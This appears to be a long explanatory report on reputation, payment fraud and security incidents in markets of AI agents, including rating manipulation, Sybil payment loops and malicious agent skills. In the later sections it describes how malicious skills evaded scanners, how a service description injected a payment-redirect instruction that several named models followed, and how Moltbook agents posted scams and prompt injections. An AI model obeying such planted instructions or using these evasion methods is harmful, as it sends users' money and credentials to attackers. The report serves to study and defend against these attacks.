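Because the registry accepts values far above 100 and far below zero, a single rating can greatly change an agent's average. If an agent has ten ratings that average 80, one rating of 190 raises the average to 90. A rival could instead post a rating of −800 and bring the average to zero. The most-rated agent in Xiong and colleagues' data had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

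The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, behaves differently. The table shows the translator's score under each method.

| False ratings added | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| One of 190 | 90 | 80 |
| One of −800 | 0 | 80 |
| Five of 100 | 86.7 | 85 |
| Nine of 100 | 89.5 | 90 |
| Ten of 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Eleven of 100 | 90.5 | 100 |

The median gives no more protection than the average against a cheat with many accounts, although a single absurd value doesn't affect it. In this example, it takes one fewer false rating to bring the median to 90 than to bring the average there. Once the false ratings outnumber the honest ones, the cheat can choose the median.

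Most agents have too few ratings for either method to resist manipulation. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. For labels that seem to use a 100-point scale, Xiong and colleagues calculated how many extra ratings of 100 would raise an agent's score to 90. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

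These attacks work against software that counts every reviewer equally. The registry's own averaging function requires a list of reviewers, so a buyer with a good list would be safe from the attacks, but the buyer would first have to know which reviewers to include.

### What a false rating costs

A reviewer pays only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee per rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. The translator's ten false ratings would cost about 55 cents on Ethereum and less than 3 cents on Base.

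To gauge the money at stake, Xiong and colleagues added up the x402 payments they could trace to individual agents on Base. Among agents that had received any, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one rating, and the mean was $16.74. The comparison with the cost of a rating is rough, because $0.70 is what an agent had already earned, not what a better score would add. The totals also leave out payments that went through escrow or into an account shared by several agents.

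The possible gain from one fraud is a better measure. In the earlier pump example, the seller keeps about $19 more if it skips the human review. That would pay for roughly 7,000 false ratings on Base, or 345 on Ethereum. Even an average x402 payment of 26 cents would cover 96 ratings on Base. A careful cheat must also fund each new account and may want to give it a plausible history. But these extra costs would have to be thousands of times the Base fee to deter a $19 fraud that needs one false rating.

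### Reviewers whose money has a common source

The low price shows that manipulation is possible. To find out how common it is, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account got its first money. They treated two reviewers as possibly coordinated if the same account first funded both, directly or through a chain of other accounts. They then recalculated agents' scores without these reviewers' ratings.

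| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a rating from them | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some of the groups look like deliberate promotion. On Base, one party funded 80 reviewer accounts through the same contract. Each account gave ten ratings of 100, and 79 of them were never active again. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 ratings for three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100. Flagged reviewers on Ethereum also concentrated on agents that a buyer might hire. They had rated 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a service, but only 9% of those with no link to a file.

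The largest group on BSC is harder to explain as fraud. Its 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the blockchain's total, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. A seller buying false praise would want a higher score. Where BSC agents also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged ratings lowered their scores by a median of 9 points. Flagged ratings raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum and made almost no difference on Base. Sellers may have been attacking rivals on BSC, but a program that fills the registry with routine scores would leave a similar pattern. Xiong and colleagues describe the largest groups' behaviour as more like automated seeding than independent reviews.

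Shared funding is also an indirect sign of coordination. Many people fund a new account from an exchange, and if the exchange pays out from an ordinary account, its customers would appear to share a funder. Xiong and colleagues leave out funding by smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but this wouldn't exclude such an exchange. A platform that sets up accounts for its users could cause the same mistake. The method can also miss a cheat who funds each account from a different source, because the accounts would look like independent reviewers.

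On Base, only 770 ratings included proof of payment, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without proof. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof means little, because nobody verifies it. However, 669 of the 770 ratings cite an x402 payment, and 668 of those payments did go into an escrow account that many sellers share. The records don't show which agent each payment was for, so it is hard to tell whether the reviewers were sellers who paid themselves or real customers whom the funding test wrongly flagged.

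Nobody has shown that buyers lost money by relying on these ratings. Xiong and colleagues did not study how buyers used them, and there may have been few buyers to mislead. The measurements are strong evidence that the ratings are a poor basis for trust, but only weak evidence of how much fraud took place.

### How many reviewers an agent has

Ratings can also be counted by the address that wrote them, without tracing who funded whom. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) uses Liu's data on the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, with records up to 9 April. Only 67 of these agents listed a service, and 628 had a rating. One address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings (66%), and five addresses wrote 92%.

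Only 18 of the 628 rated agents had ratings from more than one address. For the other 610, a buyer checking the score would see one reviewer's opinion, even if every rating was honest. The dominant reviewer may have been a testing service rather than a cheat. These agents are also unusual, because Ethereum received more than 13,000 registrations on launch day. Their records overlap with those of Xiong and colleagues, so the two studies aren't independent, but the conclusion that scores come from very few reviewers doesn't depend on the funding test.

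Results on Ethereum were similar two months later. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* counted about 34,000 agents there by 9 June. About 95% had no reviewer, 1,473 had one, and only 35 had more than four. Agents rarely rated each other. In the discussion, one reader asked whether agents might be working together and judging each other outside the blockchain. If so, the registry would show only part of the trust between them.

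Registrations have continued to grow. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based AI markets by October. That figure may cover more blockchains than the three in the earlier count, so the two can't be used to calculate a growth rate. For the quality of ratings, the paper still relies on Xiong and colleagues' data from May.

### Filtering as somebody else's job

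The second draft of ERC-8004 says that cheats can still inflate an agent's reputation with Sybil identities. It describes the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and leaves others to build services that judge the reviewers. According to RNWY, Davide Crapis, one of the standard's designers, expects independent "watchtowers" to test what agents claim and post the results as ratings. RNWY builds reputation tools, so it has a commercial interest in people needing them.

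This division of work makes sense because a fixed formula on a blockchain would be hard to change once cheats had learned to exploit it, while competing services can revise theirs. Public records also allowed outsiders to find the suspicious groups, which is much harder on a platform that keeps its data private. RNWY reports that the designers considered requiring proof of payment but did not want to tie the registry to one payment system.

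But a filter can only select from the ratings that exist. If Xiong and colleagues' test is roughly right, a perfect filter would leave 87% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings. RNWY also reports Crapis's view that ratings should become more accurate over time, as product reviews do when a product is good. This requires honest ratings to outnumber false ones eventually, though a false rating costs a fraction of a cent and an honest one requires a real purchase and some effort afterwards.

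### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry hide agents that fail a standard test of whether they are active, and that it set a unit and a range for each label. These changes would be fairly easy to make and would remove much of the confusion that honest users cause. They would do little to stop a cheat who runs a working server and posts ratings of 100 under the correct label.

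Other recommendations are aimed at cheats. The registry could use a median rating and limit how much each reviewer counts, which would have stopped the reviewer on Base who rated the same agent 1,181 times. Cheats could respond by using more accounts. The registry could then apply the limit to each group of accounts with a common funder, but cheats would fund their accounts separately, and honest customers whose accounts were funded through the same exchange might have to share a single vote.

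Requiring evidence of a payment or task would remove nearly all the present ratings, including useful ones from watchtowers unless they had their own category. Proof of payment alone would not be enough, because a seller can buy from itself. Reviewers could instead put up a deposit, larger for more influential ratings, that they lose if the rating proves false. Somebody would then have to decide which ratings were false, and honest buyers might not bother to rate a 26-cent purchase. Xiong and colleagues did not test any of these changes.

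*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to ERC-8004, discounts the scores of agents with few ratings. It halves the score of an agent with one rating and counts a score in full only once the agent has 1,024 ratings. At the median fee on Base, a cheat could buy that many ratings for $2.76, while an honest newcomer might need years to collect them. TAP would also impose penalties that follow an agent across blockchains, which requires an authority able to enforce them.

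Zhang, Luo and Kate instead limit what buyers can lose. In AgentValve, agents extend each other trust in fixed amounts of money, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust from buyer to seller can cover it. The payment reserves that amount along the whole chain. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a cheat's accounts, those accounts together can't hold more than $20 in payments that buyers have yet to rate, however many the cheat creates. Under the max-flow method described earlier, each account could have reused the same trust.

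In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is too much for most x402 payments. The system also needs a list of trusted agents to start from, and it relies on buyers to recognise bad work, because a bad rating permanently uses up the reserved trust while a good or neutral one releases it for the next payment. If a translator skips the human review and the buyer still gives it five stars, the translator can do the same to the next customer.

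## Trust computed from payment records

A false rating on ERC-8004 costs as little as a fraction of a cent, so several researchers have looked for evidence that costs more to fake. Payments are an obvious candidate because a buyer that pays a translator $28 gives up that money, and the blockchain records the transfer even if the buyer never writes a review. But a seller can pay itself and give up almost nothing. A rating based on payments is therefore useful only if it can distinguish money spent at other people's businesses from money that returns to the payer.

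### Counting sales and customers

The simplest method is usage ranking, which counts a seller's payments or its customers. Coinbase considers both when it ranks search results in its catalogue of x402 services. Binance's rival catalogue, *B402 Bazaar*, gives more weight to the number of customers, so a service with 500 payments from 200 wallets ranks above one with 1,000 payments from three. It also ignores payments below one cent. Binance says these rules make faking activity more expensive than building a useful service.

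The cost of making payments seems unlikely to stop a seller from faking a payment history. A seller that opens 200 wallets and uses them to send itself 500 one-cent payments keeps the $5. It loses only the transaction fees, which total $8.50 at 1.7 cents per payment, or nothing if a facilitator covers them.

Circular payments are also common. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. At least 21% of the payments, carrying 54% of the money, went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of each other.

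Another 64% of payments stayed within groups of linked wallets, most of which had a common funder. In one group, 337 wallets that had each received $40 or $50 made 31.6 million payments to a single address, and 98% of the money went back to the original funder. Some groups may be platforms that manage wallets for real customers, so these payments aren't necessarily fake. But a buyer that counted payments would have mistaken several such groups for the most popular sellers in the market.

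*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes TraceRank, a method that weights each payment by the payer's reputation. In the paper's example, a spam service has 10,000 payments of $1 from new wallets, while a good service has 50 experienced customers who have paid $5,000 in total. TraceRank puts the good service first because new wallets have no reputation. The method has to get payers' initial reputations from elsewhere, such as their trading records, and the paper reports no test on data. The formula also averages the reputations of a seller's payers, so one respected customer counts for as much as fifty. A cheat with one respected wallet could therefore recommend any number of its own services by paying each one a cent.

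### Starting from the buyer's own purchases

A buyer can be sure that its own past payments were real. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) used this fact to limit fraud in online marketplaces, with the max-flow method described earlier. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to rate sellers that accept x402.

Suppose a buyer has paid seller A $10 and seller B $5. Another customer has paid A $4, B $5 and a new seller $20. Each total limits how much can flow between that payer and that seller, and the new seller's rating is the most that can flow to it from the buyer through these links.

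| Route to the new seller | Buyer has paid | Other customer has paid | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through seller A | $10 | $4 | 4 |
| Through seller B | $5 | $5 | 5 |

The last pipe, from the other customer to the new seller, can carry up to $20, so all of the flow gets through and the rating is 9.

Suppose the other customer is an impostor that the new seller controls. The $20 payment cost the seller nothing, because it paid itself. But the impostor also had to spend $9 at A and B, which belong to other people. Splitting the $9 among nine impostors would still produce a rating of at most 9, so extra identities don't raise that limit.

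This plain version caps every rating at the $15 that the buyer has spent. Many sellers reach the cap and tie, so Ramji and colleagues also tried two looser versions. Suppose a third customer has paid $14 each to A and the new seller. The plain rating rises only to the cap of 15. One looser version calculates each customer's flow separately and adds the results, which gives 9 + 10 = 19.

Ramji and colleagues prefer a version called amplified flow, which multiplies the buyer's payment to each shared seller by the number of that seller's customers who have also paid the new seller. The buyer's $10 at A then counts as $20, so the full $18 that the two customers spent there counts toward the rating. Adding the 5 from B gives a rating of 23. In all three versions, impostors must spend at least a dollar at honest sellers for each point of rating, as long as the cheat controls none of the sellers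 the buyer has already paid.

### Predicting the next seller

Ramji and colleagues did this work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), USDC made up 98.8% of x402's dollar volume on Ethereum-compatible blockchains. Circle would benefit if records of such payments became a standard source of trust.

Their data cover 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains, worth $6.1 million, over 157 days from March to August 2026. The median payment was one cent. For each buyer, they rated sellers using the 90 days before 21 June, then checked which seller new to that buyer the buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 made a payment in those 30 days, and 813 of these tried a new seller that already had at least two customers. These 813 had spent $41,331 in the 90 days, about 1% of all spending.

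The table compares amplified flow with three other methods. Collaborative filtering, a common way to recommend products, counts how many customers of the buyer's past sellers have also paid the new seller. Each cost is the amount a cheat would have to spend to reach that position in the rankings of all 813 buyers.

| Method | Seller chosen next was ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
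|---|---|---|---|
| Usage ranking | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow reached 23.6% when Ramji and colleagues used the logarithm of each payment total, which keeps one large payment from dominating. That is more than six times the rate for usage ranking, but it beats collaborative filtering by only about three buyers out of 813. Its main advantage is that it is more expensive to manipulate. Without the logarithm, first place costs a cheat 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under collaborative filtering. Ramji and colleagues don't give the cost with the logarithm, which may be lower because logarithms shrink large honest payments more than an impostor's many small ones.

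The data may also include trade that wasn't real. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but not payments within the linked groups that Ling and colleagues found. Some of the 813 buyers could be wallets that an operator was moving from one of its own services to another.

### What first place really costs

Usage ranking looks like the hardest method to manipulate only because one seller had so many payments that a cheat would need 12.8 million to overtake it, at a fee of 1.7 cents each. Reaching the top 25 would cost only $310. Ramji and colleagues also define usage ranking as a count of different buyers, whereas this calculation counts payments. If buyers were counted, first place would cost at most about $2,300, because there were only 136,646 of them.

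Amplified flow is much weaker when a cheat targets one rich buyer. The biggest spender among the 813 had paid sellers $12,612, and a cheat can reach first place in that buyer's ranking for $291. The cheat would profit by defrauding the buyer of more than 2.3% of what it spends in 90 days. Reaching the 79 biggest spenders, who account for 91% of the money, costs $5,490. Under collaborative filtering, the same two attacks cost $1.86 and $53.

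The 20% figure also depends on who pays the fees. Ramji and colleagues count the fee as part of each payment, so a one-cent purchase adds 2.7 cents to a rating. If a facilitator covers the fee, the impostor spends only one cent, and an attack made of such purchases would cost roughly $3,000 instead of $8,259. Leaving fees out of the ratings would fix this and reduce correct predictions only from 22.8% to 22.5%.

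A dishonest seller may also need what it buys from honest sellers. For example, the pump maker and a dishonest translator might both buy from the same terminology database. If the translator needs the database anyway, it can pay its own translation service from the same wallet and get a rating at almost no extra cost.

The guarantee fails completely if the cheat controls a seller that the buyer has already paid. Suppose the cheat owns seller A in the example. An impostor can then pay A $10 and get it back. Plain maximum flow limits the rating gained this way to 10, the amount the buyer has paid A. Amplified flow has no such limit, because each new impostor multiplies the buyer's payment again. A hundred impostors could produce a rating of 1,000 for about $3.40 in fees. The cheat can get into this position by selling the buyer something simple and delivering it honestly. Amplified flow, the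 version that predicts best, is therefore riskier than plain maximum flow for a buyer that may have dealt with a cheat.

### Limiting the payment instead

AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, limits payments along chains of trust instead of scoring sellers. Suppose the pump maker has extended $30 of trust to a terminology firm, which has extended $30 to a translator. The pump maker can pay the translator $28, and AgentValve reserves that amount on each link. A second $28 order along the same chain would fail because each link has only $2 left.

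What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback.

| Feedback from the buyer | The $28 reserved on each link | New trust from buyer to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Released | $28 |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Released | None |
| Bad | Permanently lost | None |

Any chain from an honest buyer to a cheat must include a link where an honest agent has trusted a cheat, so adding false identities behind that link doesn't raise the limit on losses. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network based on real Ethereum transactions. Under simple global ratings, the amount at risk had no such limit and grew in proportion to the number of identities. The test confirms that the software follows the proof, but no agent in it tried to deceive a buyer.

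The limit also blocks many honest payments. The Ethereum network had 1,055 agents and 1,628 links between them. Of 100 sample payments, 44 were too large for any combination of chains to cover. With chains of up to ten links, AgentValve approved 50 of the 100. In artificial networks of up to 8,192 agents, it approved 98% or more of payments when it could combine at least two such chains. But those networks had six links per agent, and real markets may never become so well connected.

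A dishonest buyer can also do damage by falsely reporting bad work, which destroys trust along the whole chain, including trust between honest agents. AgentValve makes this expensive because a buyer gains the trust it needs only by paying honest sellers and giving good feedback. With chains of up to ten links, each dollar a buyer pays this way lets it destroy at most $9 of trust between honest agents. A buyer can also tie up trust by placing one order after another and staying silent until each deadline. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

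The most realistic evidence for limits of this kind comes from trade between people, not agents. Post and colleagues collected 8.9 million pieces of feedback from eBay's British site over 90 days. Their system, on which AgentValve builds, would have wrongly flagged between 1% and 5% of sales that received good feedback, depending on the type of goods. They calculated from sellers' totals that it would have flagged £164,791 worth of sales with negative feedback, 36% of all such sales. Not all of these were frauds, and the test for wrongly flagged sales left out anyone with fewer than five transactions, so it provides little evidence about newcomers.

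### Newcomers

Like other scores that start from the buyer's own partners, Anduin's ratings don't help new buyers or new sellers. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a vetted list. Even buyers with a history sometimes had no route to the right seller. For 9% of the 813 buyers, the seller they chose next was not among the candidates.

AgentValve relies on a group of trusted agents to let newcomers in. A new buyer can make its first purchase through one of them. A new seller pays a nonrefundable fee and receives the same amount of trust. For example, a translator that wanted a first order of $28 would have to pay a $28 fee. If it stole from that first customer and the customer reported it, it would only break even. But an honest translator would also make no profit on the order, even if the work cost it nothing.

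Post and colleagues suggested that newcomers with nobody in the market to vouch for them pay a deposit, which they can withdraw later unless they cheat. This seems fairer than a fee, but somebody has to hold the deposits.

### Sellers that turn dishonest

Post and colleagues describe an eBay seller that traded honestly for a while, then took payment for a large number of goods that it never delivered. Another seller made more money from two expensive frauds than from hundreds of honest sales. Capping the payments a seller can hold before buyers judge its work reduces both dangers. If ten satisfied customers have each given a translator $28 of trust, and it has no other trust, its cap is $280. Each bad rating then lowers the cap, so if its victims notice, the translator can steal only about as much as it has honestly earned.

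Anduin offers no such protection, because it uses payments alone and buyers have no way to complain. A cheated customer's $28 payment still counts in the seller's favour for 90 days. The proof that ratings are costly to fake doesn't cover this case, because Ramji and colleagues assume that no honest customer has paid the cheat. They assume this because they treat any such payment as a sign of genuine service.

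AgentValve also fails if the victims don't notice, and their good feedback then raises the translator's limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentValve limits the amount at risk at any one time, not the total that buyers lose over the years. They suggest longer feedback deadlines for some services, although this would tie up trust for longer. Refunds cause a similar problem, because a seller can return a payment after good feedback and the trust that the payment created remains.

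### Popularity and quality

Ramji and colleagues tested whether their ratings predict what buyers choose, but buyers can choose badly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) points out that an agent can pay the agreed price for data and still use figures from the wrong market. The payment record looks the same whether the agent uses figures from the right market or the wrong one.

Repeat purchases are better evidence, because a dissatisfied buyer would probably go elsewhere. But 51% of the buyer–seller pairs in Anduin's data had only one payment between them. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer had paid a seller instead of the amount paid, amplified flow ranked the next seller first for 25.5% of buyers, its best result. Counting days also forces an impostor to spread its purchases over many days. Ramji and colleagues left this measure out of their cost comparison because they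 couldn't put a price on waiting. The measure would still favour a fluent translator that skips the human check, since the translator's customers have no reason to leave.

In *Internet 3.0*, Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) propose measuring usage and competence separately. Buyers would regularly report how many calls they made to each agent, how many succeeded, and how the agent did on quality, speed and cost. Agents could confirm the number of calls, and the market would audit 1% to 5% of the reports. This would distinguish popular agents from good ones, but only to the extent that buyers are honest and can judge the work. The proposal has so far been tried only in simulations.

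### Tiny payments and privacy

AgentValve's approval fee is reasonable for a $28 translation but too high for most x402 payments. Anduin costs nothing extra per purchase because it uses records of past payments. A buyer could therefore use Anduin to choose among cheap data services and pay for AgentValve's protection only on larger orders.

Both systems need a public record of who paid whom. Competitors can read it to learn which suppliers a company uses, and a cheat can use it to work out which sellers its impostors should buy from to win a particular buyer's trust. A company can hide its habits by using a new wallet for each purchase, but a new wallet has no history and so no ratings. If the company runs all its agents from one wallet, their histories mix, and an agent looking for a translator gets recommendations based partly on what another agent paid for weather data. The reports that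 Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose contain only totals and no customer data, but they still identify the caller and the agent it called. Hiding those names too would make it harder for outsiders to spot a seller that was paying itself.

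## Reported incidents and security case studies

Payment records can show how a seller might fake its standing, but not whether a buyer has lost money by trusting it. Incident reports could show such losses, and security firms and academics have published many reports since January 2026. A few record a real loss, but most describe either malicious material found in use or a researcher's demonstration that an attack would work. None of the cases below documents a loss from one agent buying a service from another.

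### Add-ons that steal passwords

Agents can gain new abilities from add-ons called skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes a typical skill as a folder containing a file of instructions for the agent to follow and sometimes scripts that the agent runs with its own privileges. Anyone can publish skills in public directories such as ClawHub, which serves users of OpenClaw. If a skill is advertised as a tool for summarising spreadsheets but also copies the user's passwords, its publisher has committed fraud even if the skill is free.

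The security firm Koi Security began checking ClawHub in late January 2026 and found a coordinated campaign. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, and one account had published 677 of them. The skills collected passwords, access keys and data from cryptocurrency wallets. Their publishers gave them names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings so that they ranked above legitimate ones.

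The campaign was easy to mount because listing was free and required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. No directory tied accounts to verified identities, so nobody could distinguish the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance. A directory that admitted only known publishers would probably have stopped the campaign, but it would also have excluded many honest but unknown publishers.

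Identity checks would have helped less against a campaign that began in July. An attacker published "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents, which installed malware on Windows computers. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports the security firm AIR Security's count of 487 public code repositories that still carried the malware on 26 November. Of these, 413 were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen access token to add the malware to them. An identity check on those 20 would have found a genuine developer. The theft of the token is a real loss, though the attacker may not have used a skill to steal it.

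In June, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, described a skill named "DeepSeek-Claw". According to *SKILLLITE*'s (2026) summary of the case, the skill tricked developers and agents into carrying out a malicious installation.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they reflected a few large campaigns. Most did what malicious software packages have done for years, so the sample is better evidence about open software directories than about trade between agents.

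### How many skills are malicious

Published counts differ by a factor of more than a hundred when expressed as a share of all skills.

| What the researchers counted | Malicious skills | All skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public directories, confirmed by behaviour | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Seven directories, confirmed by hand | 400 | about 150,000 | 0.27% |
| Known cases on ClawHub | 335 | more than 5,700 | about 6% |
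| Cisco's figure for ClawHub | more than 800 | about 4,000 | about 20% |

The two low figures come from wide searches in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) and *MalSkills* (2026). The 6% is calculated from numbers in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). *SKILLLITE* quotes the figure from Cisco, which makes network equipment and security products.

Part of the gap comes from how skills are counted. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, counted a skill again whenever somebody republished it under another name. By that method, the busiest account in the February campaign would add 677 to a total, while a count of publishers would add one. The researchers also ran out of time to review everything their scanner had flagged, so their total is too low.

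The percentage of skills that are malicious also depends on the date of the total used. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covered 35,878 submitted skills. The 1,184 malicious skills from February would be 3% of a collection that large, but 21% of one with 5,700.

These shares don't measure the chance that a skill will harm the person who installs it. Estimating that chance would also require a count of genuine installations, and download figures are a poor substitute because attackers inflate them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the firm Zenity Labs found one family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads. The attackers had copied harmless skills and added the malicious code later, so many people may have downloaded a harmless version.

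### A fake skill with borrowed stars

In June 2026, AIR tested on real users whether the usual signs of trust would expose a suspicious skill. It wrote one that claimed to build web pages with a Google design tool, and got it accepted into a collection of 156 skills on the code-sharing site GitHub. AIR's skill appeared with the collection's approximately 36,000 stars, GitHub's mark of approval, which users had given for other people's work. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram. The Hacker News (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried marked it as safe.

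The scanners had checked the skill's own files, which were harmless. But the skill relied on an outside web page that AIR controlled, and AIR changed the page once the skill had spread. Agents that followed the new page sent AIR their users' email addresses and did nothing else. A criminal could have used the same access to read files or move data.

The main problem here was that the skill gained trust from being listed in a directory. The directory wasn't entirely open, because somebody had to accept the skill, which took a few days. A closed directory that reviewed each skill once could have made the same mistake. To prevent it, a directory would have to host everything a skill relies on, or review the skill again whenever any of that changed.

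AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has independently confirmed this, and AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills. The method is better supported, because another firm, Trail of Bits, had bypassed several scanners three weeks earlier. AIR also had less commercial reason to publish a test in which the existing scanners worked.

Better scanners would help, but checking their false alarms can take a lot of work. In tests by *MalSkillBench*, one scanner caught 8.7% of malicious skills and another caught 98.4%, but the results imply that the second also flagged about 23% of harmless skills. If 160 of 100,000 skills were malicious, roughly the lowest share in the table, the second scanner would catch about 157 of them and wrongly flag about 23,000 harmless ones.

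*Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that ClawHub now combines malware scanners with LLM checks, while SkillsMP, a rival directory, provides no evaluation data. *MalSkills* found malicious skills in all seven directories it searched, some of which have security checks.

### Impersonation on ClawHub and Moltbook

*Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes how outsiders listed skills on ClawHub under names that began with the official prefixes "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/". An automatically written brief, DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, puts the number of these skills at 23 and mentions no evidence of malicious code. ClawHub removed them within days and tightened its rules on names. An open directory can reserve its own name in this way and still remain open.

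Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for agents, opened in January 2026. It has topic communities and a reputation score. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that linking an agent's account to a human operator is optional. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of activity by 27,269 agents. Social engineering, which manipulates the reader through persuasion, made up 31.9% of the attacks it identified, and prompt injection made up 3.7%. Adversarial posts received six times as much engagement as normal posts.

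These figures measure attempted scams, not successful ones. An agent that replies to a scam may be disputing it or warning others, so engagement doesn't show that the scam deceived anyone. There seem to be no reliable figures for losses on Moltbook.

It is also hard to know how much of this the agents did on their own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had bypassed Moltbook's check for agents and run spam and prompt-injection campaigns. Operators also write the files that shape what real agents post. Scams on Moltbook are therefore weak evidence that LLM agents deceive others without being instructed to. Because Moltbook was open, strangers could join without a known owner. A company's private network would have kept them out, but its agents would meet only each other.

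### Payments to the wrong party

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) lists 33 vulnerabilities in two systems for coordinating agents, CoralOS and Fetch.ai's uAgents, and in Google's payment protocol AP2. One of the 33 is a combination of three others.

When a CoralOS server hires an agent on another server, it requests a payment address from that server and uses it without checking who owns it. A malicious server could supply the address of an attacker's wallet. The buyer's LLM isn't involved in this step, so a better model wouldn't prevent this fraud.

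In this demonstration, Louck ran CoralOS's code against a dishonest test server and stopped before any money moved. For AP2, Louck established 13 of the 14 flaws only by analysing Google's sample code, which a company may change before using. Google declined the reports under its reward programme for security flaws, and the makers of the other two systems had not responded when the study appeared in July.

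Louck reports a 100% success rate for the attacks run on live software, so the flawed code fails every time once an attacker is in position, but getting into that position can be hard. To plant false entries in CoralOS's marketplace or Fetch.ai's directory of agents, the attacker in Louck's tests would have to control the directory or redirect its internet traffic. The weakness is again trust in a directory, and a closed system would share it if it accepted unsigned entries from its own directory.

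A list of approved payment addresses would prevent the wallet attack, as Louck acknowledges, but none of the three systems has one by default. An operator that adds one in effect closes its side of the market, because its agents can then pay only approved addresses. Louck's alternative is a filter between agents and services that requires signed replies and proof of who owns a payment address. It blocked most of the attacks routed through it, but fourteen of the flaws lie in parts of the systems it doesn't cover. It also needs directories that sign their entries and a trusted way to look up identities.

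The success of one attack did depend on the model. A payment service's description included an instruction to send payments to a different address, supposedly to comply with marketplace rules. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the instruction in every trial and GPT-4o in 68%, while Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Models' responses to manipulated descriptions varied just as widely in simulated markets. An attacker can write such a description without breaking into any system if the market lets anyone list a service.

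### Unpaid work on x402

Two studies from May 2026 show that buyers can also cheat sellers. A blockchain accepts each x402 payment authorisation only once, but a seller's server may accept it repeatedly if it doesn't record which ones it has seen. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) sent many copies of one $0.001 payment to a live service that uses test money. In the worst round, the service delivered 248 times and received one payment. On the researchers' own server, recording used payments stopped the extra deliveries.

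Services that charge after delivery may not get paid. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* tested an AI service that checked a buyer's spending limit before answering but collected the money afterwards. The service answered all 50 requests in a burst but collected payment for only four. It delivered about 4.7 cents' worth of work and received about 0.1 cents.

Buyers can also lose money. Li and colleagues showed that anyone who sees a payment authorisation in transit can submit it early. The seller then receives the money, but its server refuses the service because the authorisation has already been used. A dishonest seller could already take the money and send rubbish, but this flaw would let it cause the failure deliberately and blame a technical fault.

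Fraud can also begin before payment. Li and colleagues simulated x402 service searches using a public catalogue and added their own listings. A single listing with a carefully written description won about 70% of the choices made by three LLMs. Five listings from one attacker won 60%, but five places in a shortlist of ten would win 50% by chance. Both methods are cheap because listing is free.

The payment flaws are mostly software errors, which a closed system could also contain. But a company that sells only to registered customers could bill the buyer that took 248 deliveries. An x402 buyer needs no account, so the seller may know only its wallet address and has to bear the loss. The open market is still partly centralised. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* reports that one facilitator handled payments for 195 of 263 active sellers on Base, so a fault there, or its repair, could affect most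 of them.

### Losses that nobody sees

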